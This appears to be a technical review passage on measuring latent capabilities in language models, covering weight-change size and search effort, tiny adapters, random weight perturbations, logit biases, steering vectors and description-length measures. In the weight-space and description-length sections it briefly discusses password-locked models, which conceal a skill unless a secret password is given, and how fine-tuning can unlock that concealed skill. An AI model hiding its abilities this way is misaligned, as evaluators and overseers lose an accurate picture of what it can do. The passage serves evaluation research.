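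The disguised-number experiments fit this account. In one, Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained problems so that each answer went into the next problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts greatly improved the model's performance on them if its fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but brought no improvement if it had been fine-tuned only on the separate problems. The researchers say this is in tension with Yuan's result. One difference is that their reinforcement learning started with chains of at least three parts, while Yuan and colleagues trained on the shortest possible combinations, where a lucky success is more likely. Neither study tested whether this difference explains the disagreement.

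Studies closer to ordinary mathematics have found similar results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on pairs of separate mathematical skills often exceeded 69% on each skill but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the skills separately may not be enough for the combined tasks. A model could plausibly fail this way on the token game from the 2024 AIME. It may be able to follow the game's rules, find a pattern in a table and count the multiples of 5 up to 2024, yet never try making the table.

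### Usable parts in an untrained network

The circuit sense can count too much as latent, just as a definition that allows any prompt can. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, set the inner layers of transformers at random and trained only the embedding layers, which turn tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into token scores at the output. The resulting models could do modular arithmetic and decimal addition, look up items they had seen paired together, and check whether parentheses were balanced. The inner layers therefore had everything these tasks required of them before any training, given a suitable way of encoding the input. If any usable part is enough, a network with random weights has a latent capability for addition.

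But choosing a suitable encoding can solve much of the problem in advance. For example, if each hour on a clock is represented as an angle, adding hours is just rotation. In a pretrained model, by contrast, a part has to work with the activations that ordinary text produces. This is why the comparisons with random directions matter so much in the studies by Ward, Venhoff and Du. If arbitrary directions had worked as well as the ones they found, the results would have shown only that large networks can respond usefully to many kinds of changes to their activations.

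Those controls show that a part is special within its model, but measuring how much it helps to have the part before fine-tuning begins requires a comparison with a model that lacks it. Qu's experiment provides that comparison. After the same 300 mixed examples, and before any reinforcement learning, the models that had already learned G solved between 19.2% and 96.0% of the mixed problems in a single attempt. Those that had to learn G from the mixed examples solved between 0.1% and 0.5%. Knowing both parts gave no benefit by itself in the 64-sample test, but it made a small amount of further training far more effective. For long mathematical reasoning, the equivalent comparison would need two base models that differ only in whether pretraining taught them the steps.

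## A small change to the weights is enough

Qu's models needed at most a few hundred mixed examples before they began to combine operations they already knew. In the weight-space sense, which is based on this kind of nearness, a capability is latent if a small or easily found change to the weights produces it. These are separate conditions, since a small change can be hard to find and a large one can be easy to find, but people often merge them by saying that a base model is only a short distance from the fine-tuned one.

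Write $\theta_0$ for the original weights, $\Delta$ for the change and $s$ for the score on a task. Going by size, a capability is latent at score $\tau$ if

$$\text{there is a } \Delta \text{ such that } \lVert\Delta\rVert\le B \ \text{ and } \ s(\theta_0+\Delta)\ge\tau,$$

where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ stands for whatever measure of size a study uses and $B$ for its limit. Going by effort, the capability is latent if a stated method, starting from $\theta_0$, reaches the score within a stated number of gradient steps, examples or random tries.

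### Size and effort

Researchers measure the size of a weight change in several ways, which can give conflicting results. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. One can also count the weights that changed, or the numbers that training was free to choose. Adding 0.001 to all 7 billion weights of a model changes every weight and has a norm of about 84, but a single number describes it. Adding 10 to one weight changes only that weight and has a norm of 10.

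A tiny change to the weights can be hard to find. Suppose a model solves a task only after 20 particular weights each move by 0.001, some up and some down. The whole change has a norm of about 0.0045. If the model fails completely unless all 20 moves go the right way, a search can only try combinations of directions. There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, so it needs about half a million tries on average. Gradient descent doesn't help, because adjusting any one weight leaves the score at zero. Now suppose the same change is needed, but each correct move raises the score by 5 points. A search can then start from any combination, reverse one move at a time and keep whatever helps, which takes about 20 tries.

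Conversely, a change that is very large by norm can be easy to find. Doubling every weight in a model's last layer doubles the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, which has the same effect as halving the sampling temperature. Anyone could find this change by adjusting a single number.

An evaluator who wants to know what an hour of fine-tuning could bring out of a model needs evidence about how much effort that takes. Greenblatt and colleagues provided such evidence by counting the demonstrations needed to unlock a password-locked model. The argument that fine-tuning can't have taught a model much because it changed the weights so little is about the size of the change rather than the effort required.

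### Low-rank updates and intrinsic dimension

Full fine-tuning can give every weight its own change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, is much more restricted. It leaves each weight matrix $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. One of them starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged. The number $r$ limits the rank of the change, which is the number of independent patterns it can contain. At rank 1, every row of $BA$ is a multiple of the same row. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank-1 update takes 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Over a whole model this still adds up to a lot. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, LoRA trains at least 3 million numbers,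 as Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues note in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026).

An older idea allows fewer. Choose a random matrix $P$, keep it fixed, and write the new weights as

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz,$$

where $z$ is a short list of $d$ numbers. Training adjusts only $z$, and $P$ spreads each adjustment over all the weights. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest $d$ for which this works nearly as well as full fine-tuning, for example by reaching 90% of its score. Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer applied the idea to language models in 2020. Their finding, as Gan and Isola summarize it in *Neural Thickets* (2026), was that fine-tuning often succeeds within a surprisingly small random subspace.

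In three-dimensional space, a random straight line will almost always cross a given infinite plane but miss a given line, which a random plane would almost always hit. Similarly, a random slice with only a few dimensions will contain a solution only if solutions fill nearly all the directions around the original weights. A low intrinsic dimension is therefore evidence that solutions are plentiful, as well as evidence about the size of the change needed. It isn't evidence that few weights have to change, because $Pz$ changes all of them.

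### Thirteen trained numbers

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) measures how much of the benefit of fine-tuning comes from training only a few randomly chosen parameters. In the best case, training between 10 and 100 parameters recovered 50% of the gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. Because the parameters were chosen at random, the result doesn't depend on finding special weights, and a better choice might need fewer. The relationship between the number of parameters and the share recovered fits a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The paper suggests that such curves could help distinguish elicitation from teaching, but because the curve is smooth, someone would still have to choose the number of parameters that separates the two.

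Morris and colleagues got down to even smaller numbers with a method called TinyLoRA. They start from the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 patterns in order of strength. For each weight matrix they keep the two strongest patterns and recombine them:

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the decomposition, the $P_i$ are fixed random $2 \times 2$ matrices, and training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. Different weight matrices can share the same $v_i$, so 13 numbers (26 bytes) can adjust a whole network.

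Training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the GSM8K test from 76% to 91%. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. But Morris and colleagues also report a score of 88.2% for the model before this training, taken from another team's evaluation. From that baseline, the gain from 13 numbers is less than 4 points. The difference between the two starting scores may come from the prompt or the grading, and if so, much of the larger gain may too. Harder tests leave more room for improvement. The table shows results for the same model after training on competition mathematics.

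| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training 13 parameters recovered about two-thirds of the average gain from full training, and training 196 recovered 87%. A mathematics-specialized model of the same size needed more, recovering 29% of the gain with 196 parameters and 70% with 392. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already store the knowledge it needs, so only its style has to change. They say that learning to write longer answers, for example, might take few parameters.

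These updates are tiny, but finding them took many attempts. On GSM8K, each run went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts per problem, or about 90,000 attempts, and the researchers tried seven learning rates at each size. Much of that effort was due to the use of reinforcement learning. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, replaced it with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next one. With up to four trained numbers, this matched or beat the gains from reinforcement learning. When they optimized the accuracy of greedy decoding directly, it took about 2,000 attempts on average to overtake the score that reinforcement learning reached after 101,000. The number of attempts therefore depends on the method as well as the model, and a slow search with one method doesn't show that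 the change is hard to find with every method.

The number of parameters needed also depends on the model family. On GSM8K, Morris and colleagues found that Llama barely improved when they trained fewer than five parameters, while a Qwen model gained about 5 points from training one. Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suspect differences in architecture or pretraining, possibly including that Qwen models had already seen similar problems. If Qwen's pretraining covered more of the skill, then the weight-space sense correctly counts the skill as closer to present in Qwen, because less had to change. But if pretraining included the test problems, the small update partly brought out memorized answers. In either case, the 13-parameter result is about one family of models, and mostly about its instruction-tuned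 members.

### Why supervised fine-tuning needed more

Morris and colleagues also trained the same model by SFT instead of reinforcement learning. Its GSM8K score was 83% when they trained 13 parameters and 84% when they trained 120, compared with 91% and 95% for reinforcement learning. SFT worked best with at least a million parameters. They estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning.

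Their explanation is that SFT has to reproduce everything in the example answers. If an example opens with "First, let us find the number of apples", training raises the probability of those words as well as of the arithmetic. The SFT formula doesn't distinguish what helps from what is only the writer's phrasing. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the result. Habits of wording that don't affect the result tend to cancel out over many attempts, so a small update has less information to store.

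SFT could also have reached the 13-number setting that scored 91%, since its update had the same form. It missed that setting because it maximizes the probability of the example answers, and the setting that does this best need not be the one that solves the most problems. So a large update after SFT isn't good evidence that the capability requires one, since some of the change may have gone into imitating the style of the examples. Morris and colleagues add that the result could be different if the examples were the model's own answers. Training on reasoning traces from a stronger model is closer to the case they tested, because the traces contain that model's style as well as its method.

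### Random changes that help

Gan and Isola measured effort in the most direct way, by changing the weights at random and counting how often the model improved. They define the solution density at margin $m$ as

$$\delta(m)=\Pr_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[s(\theta_0+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta_0)+m\big].$$

The density is the probability that adding an independent random number to every weight raises the score by at least $m$. At a density of 1%, a random search needs about 100 tries on average to find such a change. The margin $m$ has to be well above zero, because a change that only affects which mistakes a model makes will raise the score about half the time.

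With $\sigma=0.005$, the density rose steadily with size across the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, at several margins. Gan and Isola compare finding a solution around a small model to finding a needle in a haystack, which requires a guided method such as gradient descent. They describe large models as surrounded by a "thicket" of solutions, many of which can be found by guessing. Changes that improved a model on one task tended to make it worse on others.

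A small experiment suggests that varied pretraining matters. The task was to continue curves, and a simple network was tested on a straight line. Random changes to the weights of an untrained network barely affected its predictions. A network pretrained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect. But when pretraining had included waves, lines and several other shapes, random changes to the weights made the network continue the test line in many different ways, some of them much better than the original.

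These random changes are very large by most measures. They alter every weight and have no low-rank structure, and in a model with 7 billion parameters their norm would be about 418. TinyLoRA's change, by contrast, consists of only 13 numbers, but finding them took about 90,000 attempts. Calling both results evidence of a "short distance" hides this difference.

To turn random changes into a training method, Gan and Isola tried up to 5,000 of them, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of problems, and had the 50 resulting models vote on each answer. The method was competitive with standard reinforcement learning given the same training compute, and it also worked on OLMo-3-7B, a base model. On GSM8K, it brought Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 86.7%. About 19 points of the gain came from answers that were already right but in a format the grader rejected, and 12.3 points came from correcting wrong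 answers. The best single model did substantially worse than the vote, which matters for the definition because the vote relies on 50 changes to the weights rather than one.

### The same gains with the weights left alone

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) replied to this work in October in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They reproduced the gains and then asked how much of the network must change to produce them. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, changing a single component in the first block of layers recovered at least 85% of the gain.

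They then left the whole network alone. Instead, they drew a random number for each token in the vocabulary and added it to that token's logit, the score that the softmax turns into a probability:

$$\ell'=\ell+\sigma\epsilon.$$

The random numbers $\epsilon$ stay the same at every step and for every question, so each draw gives a version of the model that is slightly more likely to produce some tokens and less likely to produce others. They selected the best 50 versions and had them vote, as Gan and Isola had. The table gives the results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, with 5,000 random weight changes and 1,000 random logit biases to choose from. The second column shows results for a single model made by averaging the weights of selected models, and the last shows results for a plain majority vote over samples from the original model.

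| Task | Original model | Averaged weights | Vote, weight changes | Vote, logit biases | Vote, ordinary samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 68.4% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 62.0% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 38.0% | 36.5% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| MBPP (code) | 64.3% | 66.1% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
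| ROCStories (stories) | 65.2% | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 65.3% |
| USPTO (chemistry) | 28.6% | 31.9% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

They also compared the two methods with 5,000 tries each on 28 combinations of model and task. The methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22. Logit biases did better on three combinations, all with reasoning tasks, and worse on three with other kinds of task. In their other comparisons, logit biases were usually somewhat weaker on code, stories and chemistry. The chemistry scores are hard to interpret because part of the gain came from choosing the most common answer more often.

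This weakens the claim that gains from voting reveal experts hidden near the original weights. A logit bias can only change the choice between tokens that the model already scores almost equally, and can't add a step to the network's internal computation. So the capability that voting brings out is latent in the sampling sense. The result of averaging the weights supports the same conclusion. If the selected changes had shared a helpful direction, averaging should have kept it while mostly canceling the random parts, but the averaged model was about as good as the original.

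Dufour and colleagues argue that the methods behave so similarly because a small change to the weights affects the output mainly by shifting the logits, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. On Countdown, this approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the places where a weight change altered the most likely token. The logit shifts vary with context, unlike those from a fixed bias, and the approximation gets worse as the weight changes grow.

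The solution density result still holds. It concerns single changed models, not votes, and density grows with model size, which shows that improving a larger model takes less searching. Dufour and colleagues say that their results don't rule out useful structure in the surrounding weights, and their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters. They also found that plain voting did worse on weaker models, where selecting good versions in advance still helped. But a high density should now be interpreted more modestly, since many of the nearby "experts" may differ from the original only in which of its own likely answers they give.

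### One constant vector per layer

A logit bias is the same for every question. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, asked in November how much fine-tuning can achieve with changes that are constant in this way but act inside the network. If LoRA adds $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix, and $z(x)$ is the activation that reaches the matrix for question $x$, then the contribution of LoRA splits into

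$$\Delta W z(x)=\Delta W\mu+\Delta W\big(z(x)-\mu\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation over many questions. The first term is the same for every question and the second varies. In LoRAs trained on 17 tasks and 18 models, keeping only the constant term preserved 85% of the gain. Keeping only the varying term preserved 61%. Either part can therefore produce most of the gain alone, though the constant part does better.

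They then trained the constant part directly. Their shift adapter adds one learned vector $b_\ell$ to the activation at each layer,

$$h'_\ell=h_\ell+b_\ell,$$

at every position and for every question. Its effect can still vary, because later layers combine the vector with whatever else they have computed. But it is the original network that makes the effect vary. Averaged over all the tasks and models, accuracy was 0.746 with the shift adapter, 0.745 with a rank-8 LoRA and 0.620 with no adaptation. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has about 40,000 trained numbers and the LoRA 9.2 million. Full fine-tuning reached only 0.718, but it had the same 500 training steps as the LoRA and might have done better with more.

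An effective steering vector can exist even when a natural way of looking for it fails. On nine behaviors, such as answering in French or returning the last word of the input, trained vectors scored 0.68 on average. Gröger and colleagues also tried three standard ways of computing a vector from a model's activations without training, and the best result for each behavior averaged 0.17. The vector's strength also has to be about right. At least 90% of the gain remained between 0.8 and 1.34 times the trained strength, but only half remained at around 0.6 or 1.9 times.

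Gröger and colleagues conclude that the base model already contains the expertise and needs only a constant shift. But 15 of their 18 models had been trained further after pretraining, 14 with instruction tuning and one with SFT alone. The result also held for the three base models, which scored 0.748 with the shift adapter, 0.743 with LoRA and 0.592 without adaptation. They also followed OLMo-2-7B through pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, adaptation helped mainly with text classification. After 3.9 trillion tokens, still before any instruction tuning, both the shift adapter and LoRA raised average accuracy from 0.56 to 0.72. So instruction tuning doesn't explain the result on these tasks.

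The tasks themselves are a more serious limit. Nearly all of them ask for a short answer, such as a label or one of several options. About a third of the total gain came from just two tasks, sorting news stories and encyclopedia entries by topic, where the untrained models may have lacked little besides the right labels. Gains were small on science questions, where knowledge matters more, with accuracy on one test rising from 0.893 to 0.915. Accuracy on AQuA-RAT, the only task made up of algebra problems, rose from 0.297 to 0.392. LoRA kept 83% of its gain when active only while the model read the question, and 12% when active only while the model wrote the answer. Long mathematical reasoning happens mostly while the model writes, so gains that depend on reading may not carry over to it.

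Some direct evidence comes from *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, which Gröger and colleagues cite. Sinii and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer and matched the performance of fully trained reasoning models on mathematical benchmarks. This makes it plausible that constant vectors can bring out long reasoning after reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that they can capture what a model learns from another model's traces.

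### New content in a small change

A shift adapter changes a model only by adding a constant vector at each layer, yet it can teach the model a couple of hundred arbitrary facts. The small size of such a change therefore doesn't prove that a capability was latent. Gröger and colleagues tested this with lookup tables that pair keys with values at random, which pretraining can't have taught. The shift adapter answered 181 entries correctly from a table of 200 and 216 from a table of 300, but only 115 from a table of 500. A rank-1 LoRA could still answer 95% of a 500-entry table.

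Thirteen numbers can store far less. They take up 26 bytes, which in ordinary text is just enough for the phrase "tabulate small cases first". An update that small can't contain worked solutions to hundreds of different problems, so the ability to solve them must come mostly from the original model. The update could still add a new piece of strategy, if the model is able to act on it. Such a strategy might be what the model was missing on the token game from the 2024 AIME.

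Size alone doesn't settle the question, so Gröger and colleagues propose testing the adapter on new inputs. If the gain extends to inputs the adapter never saw, the adapter brought out a capacity the model already had; if it holds only for items in the training set, the adapter memorized them. In one experiment, the lookup table's keys were the 26 letters of the alphabet, and training covered eight of them. The shift adapter then answered 28% of questions about those eight and 0.1% of questions about the rest. For behaviors such as copying the input, which were tested only on new inputs, training on 32 examples gave 92% of the gain from 80.

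The test works only if one holds out the right thing. In another experiment, the adapter had to read a list of invented words and give one of three answers, which a random table assigned by first letter. It scored 100% on lists of words it had never seen, which counts as bringing out an existing capacity under the proposed test. The base model could already recognize first letters, but the adapter learned in training which answer went with each letter. It succeeded on new words because they began with those same letters. Only testing it on new letters would have shown this, as it did in the eight-key experiment.

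Adding new computation seems harder than adding new content, at least with a constant vector. When the answer depended on the number of vowels, shift adapters stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing. A probe of the base model's activations did no better, which suggests that the model hadn't computed the count in a usable form. LoRA at rank 64 did better, though still not well, reaching 55% and 52% on the two models tested.

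The contrast is sharper at an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a rank-8 LoRA trained on 160 answers could make the model write in 40 to 42 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while a shift adapter could do so for only seven or eight. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter worked for 38 to 41. Nearly all the scripts count as latent at the earlier checkpoint if any low-rank update is considered small, but not if only constant vectors are. Gröger and colleagues accept only constant vectors, and argue that the LoRA was adding something the model still lacked.

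For reasoning traces, testing on new problems is like testing on new words, because the traces can teach a method that also works on problems they don't contain. A stricter test would hold out the method by removing every trace that tabulates small cases and fine-tuning on the rest. If the model then began to tabulate small cases on problems like the token game, and not just to write longer answers, the remaining traces couldn't have taught it to do so.

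## How many bits an adaptation adds

Prompts, sets of examples and weight changes are hard to compare when researchers count them in tokens, examples and parameters respectively. But a computer can store any of them as a file with a length in bits. Two proposals from 2026 build on this. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how long the file has to be, and Donoway and colleagues measure how much of the information in a set of examples ends up improving the model's predictions.

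### The shortest program for a task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task $T$ by a distribution of questions and a grader. A program's score is its average grade on questions from that distribution. The complexity of the task at score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}(P)\ge\delta\}.$$

The program has to contain everything it uses. The conditional complexity $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ has the same definition, except that the program can also read the weights $\theta$ of a given model, which don't count toward its length. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

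$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta).$$

A program that solves 90% of grade-school word problems without a language model would have to handle English, plan and calculate, so it would presumably be very long. With a good model, it might be a prompt and a few lines of code. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that many useful tasks have a high complexity that falls sharply once the program can use a pretrained model.

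This definition removes one source of triviality from the prompt sense. In the example of the random network that predicts the tides at Dover, the program has to contain the tide table. That makes it about as long as a program that looks up the tides without the network, so the network contains almost no information about the tides.

In the experiments, each program was a Python script plus a data file, and standard software libraries didn't count toward its size. For prompting, the file held worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and the script put them before each question. For fine-tuning on examples, the script trained the model on the examples in the file before the model answered any questions. For weight changes, the file held trained LoRA matrices, usually at 16 bits per number.

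### Compressing examples with the model

Two of these kinds of program store text, which a language model can compress very well through arithmetic coding. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities under the model. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. Any number in the final interval identifies the whole text to someone with the same model. Writing such a number takes about

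$$-\log_2 p_\theta(\text{text})=-\sum_t\log_2 p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

bits, where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10.

A 1,000-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 takes only 322 bits, or about 40 bytes, to specify, but nobody would ever obtain that exact text by sampling.

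When a program trains the model on its examples, it decodes one batch, trains the model on it and uses the updated model to decode the next. Later examples therefore tend to take fewer bits. The same examples also take fewer bits with a model that already predicts them well, so a better pretrained model can shorten the program even if it needs just as many examples.

### From 545 bytes to 6 gigabytes

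Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the largest one, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The script accounts for at least 2,832 of those bits, which leaves at most 1,526, or about 190 bytes, for the examples. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, about 275 times as long as that program, and even the longest programs did little better. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with reference translations.

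Prompts mostly did best among the shortest programs, training on examples did best at medium lengths, and stored weight changes did best among the longest. A program can change every weight and still be fairly short if it stores the training examples and redoes the training. SmolLM3, the smallest model, has 3 billion weights, so storing even one bit per weight would take 3 billion bits. The full GSM8K training set, an extended version with 395,000 worked problems, takes about 30 million bits.

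Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. With Olmo3-7B, the best GSM8K score that any program reached was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. Reaching 67.6% took a program of about 5 million bits. For pretrained SmolLM3, the score leveled off only at about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits improved either model's score very little. SmolLM3's best score also rose from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after it.

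Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this to mean that post-training makes what the model learned in pretraining accessible with a much shorter program. But SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion tokens, and both models' post-training data included material based on the GSM8K training set. Post-training may therefore have added to the weights some of the information that the program would otherwise have had to supply.

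The 6.2 gigabytes are probably also a large overestimate. That is roughly what it takes to store all of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each. The adapted weights came from training on a dataset of about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the dataset and repeated the same training should produce them while being less than a thousandth of that size.

All these lengths are upper bounds, because no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program. Counting 16 bits for every trained number also overestimates the length, since Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?* that LoRA adapters store only a couple of bits per trainable parameter. The choice of programming language also shifts the lengths by a constant. This hardly matters for a program of several megabytes, but it does matter for the 545-byte program, where the script is at least 65% of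 the total.

Nobody has measured the information in the model, $I(T_\delta;\theta)$, because there is no good estimate of the length of the shortest program that does the task without a model. A short program given the model could therefore just mean that the task is easy. The scores with random weights make this unlikely for GSM8K, at least for the methods in the study. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole curve of program length against score, because they see no principled way to choose a length below which a capability counts as latent.

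### A short description can be hard to find

Task complexity measures only the finished program, not the work of finding it. A short description does limit the data a learner needs. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains, at most $2^k$ predictors can have a description of $k$ bits or fewer. If one of them is correct, a learner that always chooses the shortest predictor consistent with its data needs on the order of $k/\epsilon$ examples to reach an error of $\epsilon$. But to find that predictor, the learner may have to check up to $2^k$ candidates.

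A short adaptation can be very hard to find, as password-locked models show. A password of ten random tokens, from a vocabulary of 65,536, takes 160 bits to specify. A program that puts it before every question brings out all of the model's hidden skill, so the conditional complexity is tiny, but someone who doesn't know the password has about $10^{48}$ possibilities to try. On a code-writing task, Hofstätter and colleagues could bring out the hidden capability only by fine-tuning, although the password would have revealed it immediately.

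One can also measure the length of a search in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of tries. Guessing a particular ten-token password takes about 2^160 tries, or 160 bits, which is also the number of bits needed to describe it. Searches that get feedback along the way can be far shorter. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained take 208 bits to store, but reinforcement learning found a good setting for them in about 90,000 attempts at problems, or about 16 bits.

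Anything that blind guessing finds quickly has a short description. In the kind of random search that Gan and Isola ran, a solution density of 1% means about 100 tries, and it takes about 7 bits to record which try succeeded. A program can rebuild the successful change from that number, since a random-number generator with the same seed reproduces the same billions of values. The program therefore needs only about 7 bits beyond the script to specify a change with an enormous norm. The reverse doesn't hold, because a short password can take longer than the age of the universe to guess.

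### Sending the answers to someone with the same model

Donoway and colleagues measure how much information a model gets from its training examples. They imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She uses the model to compress the first answer and sends it to Bob, who decodes it. Both then train on that answer, so their copies remain identical, and Alice uses the updated model to compress the next one. By the end, Bob can reproduce Alice's trained model without having received any weights from her.

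The total cost of the $n$ answers is called the prequential description length,

$$\mathrm{MDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights just before training on answer $i$. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts what it would cost to send $n$ new answers with the final model:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\mathrm{MDL}-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the final weights, usually after several more passes through the same examples, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average number of bits needed to encode a new answer. EDL is the part of the transmission that improved the model's predictions.

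For example, suppose a model trains on four answers, at either a high or a low learning rate. After further passes, both versions assign each new answer a probability of 1/2, so encoding it takes 1 bit.

| Answer | Probability, high rate | Cost in bits | Probability, low rate | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 4 | 1/16 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
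| Total (MDL) | | 8 | | 14 |
| Four new answers, final model | | 4 | | 4 |
| EDL | | 4 | | 10 |

The EDL is 4 bits in one case and 10 in the other, although the starting model, the examples and the final performance are the same. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence meaningful, because some training methods extract information from data more efficiently than others. They recommend keeping the method fixed in comparisons. Even so, EDL depends on both the model and the training method, and a badly chosen learning rate can make a latent capability seem to have required a lot of teaching. EDL can also be negative if training makes the model worse at predicting new answers.

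Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, object that EDL depends on a test set and so can't measure the trained model's complexity from the training side alone. They subtract the final model's loss on the training answers instead. They prove that when the model fits those answers almost perfectly, the expected result is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights, in a precise average sense. If a model memorizes 1,000 random yes-or-no answers, their measure counts all 1,000 bits, while the EDL is about zero because none of those bits helps with new answers.

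### What the toy models predict

Donoway and colleagues use random labels as a baseline. If every answer is a random choice from $k$ options, each takes $\log_2 k$ bits to encode before training, and a new one still takes at least that many afterward. A clearly positive EDL therefore means that the examples contained something general to learn.

The model of hypothesis collapse shows how one example can be enough to identify a rule. Suppose a learner considers eight rules equally likely, and each gives a different answer to some question. Any answer identifies the rule and provides 3 bits. If the rule settles every later answer, those answers provide no more bits. A yes-or-no answer can provide more than 3 bits if it is unlikely enough. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules gives the answer yes, a yes provides 10 bits and leaves a single rule. On average, though, the answer to such a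 question provides only about 0.01 bits, because it is almost always no.

In elicitation, the rules would be procedures that the model can already carry out, and the example would show which one to use. On the token game from the 2024 AIME, a model might be able to tabulate small cases but have many other approaches available. The toy model assumes that the right procedure is among the candidates, so it explains how elicitation could take few bits but doesn't show that a particular gain from few bits was elicitation.

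To model teaching, Donoway and colleagues borrow the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect a full set of coupons. A task has $K$ equally common concepts, and each example teaches one of them. Answers cost $\Delta$ bits more when their concept is unfamiliar. After $n$ examples, the share of concepts still unseen is about $e^{-n/K}$. Alice has paid the extra $\Delta$ once for each concept seen, about $K(1-e^{-n/K})$ times in all. New answers still cost an extra $\Delta e^{-n/K}$ on average, so

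$$\frac{\mathrm{EDL}}{n}\approx\frac{\Delta}{n}\left[K\left(1-e^{-n/K}\right)-n\,e^{-n/K}\right].$$

With 100 concepts and $\Delta=5$, the EDL per example is about 0.2 bits at 10 examples, peaks at 1.5 bits around 179 examples and falls to 0.5 bits by 1,000. The model learns little from the early examples that helps on a typical new question, and the late ones mostly repeat concepts it has already seen.

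Learning the answer format can distort this curve. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model quickly learns a phrase like "The answer is", which can produce an early burst of EDL and then a dip before the capability itself begins to develop. They recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format separately beforehand. This is difficult with reasoning traces because the method is in the thousands of tokens before the answer, mixed with the writer's phrasing.

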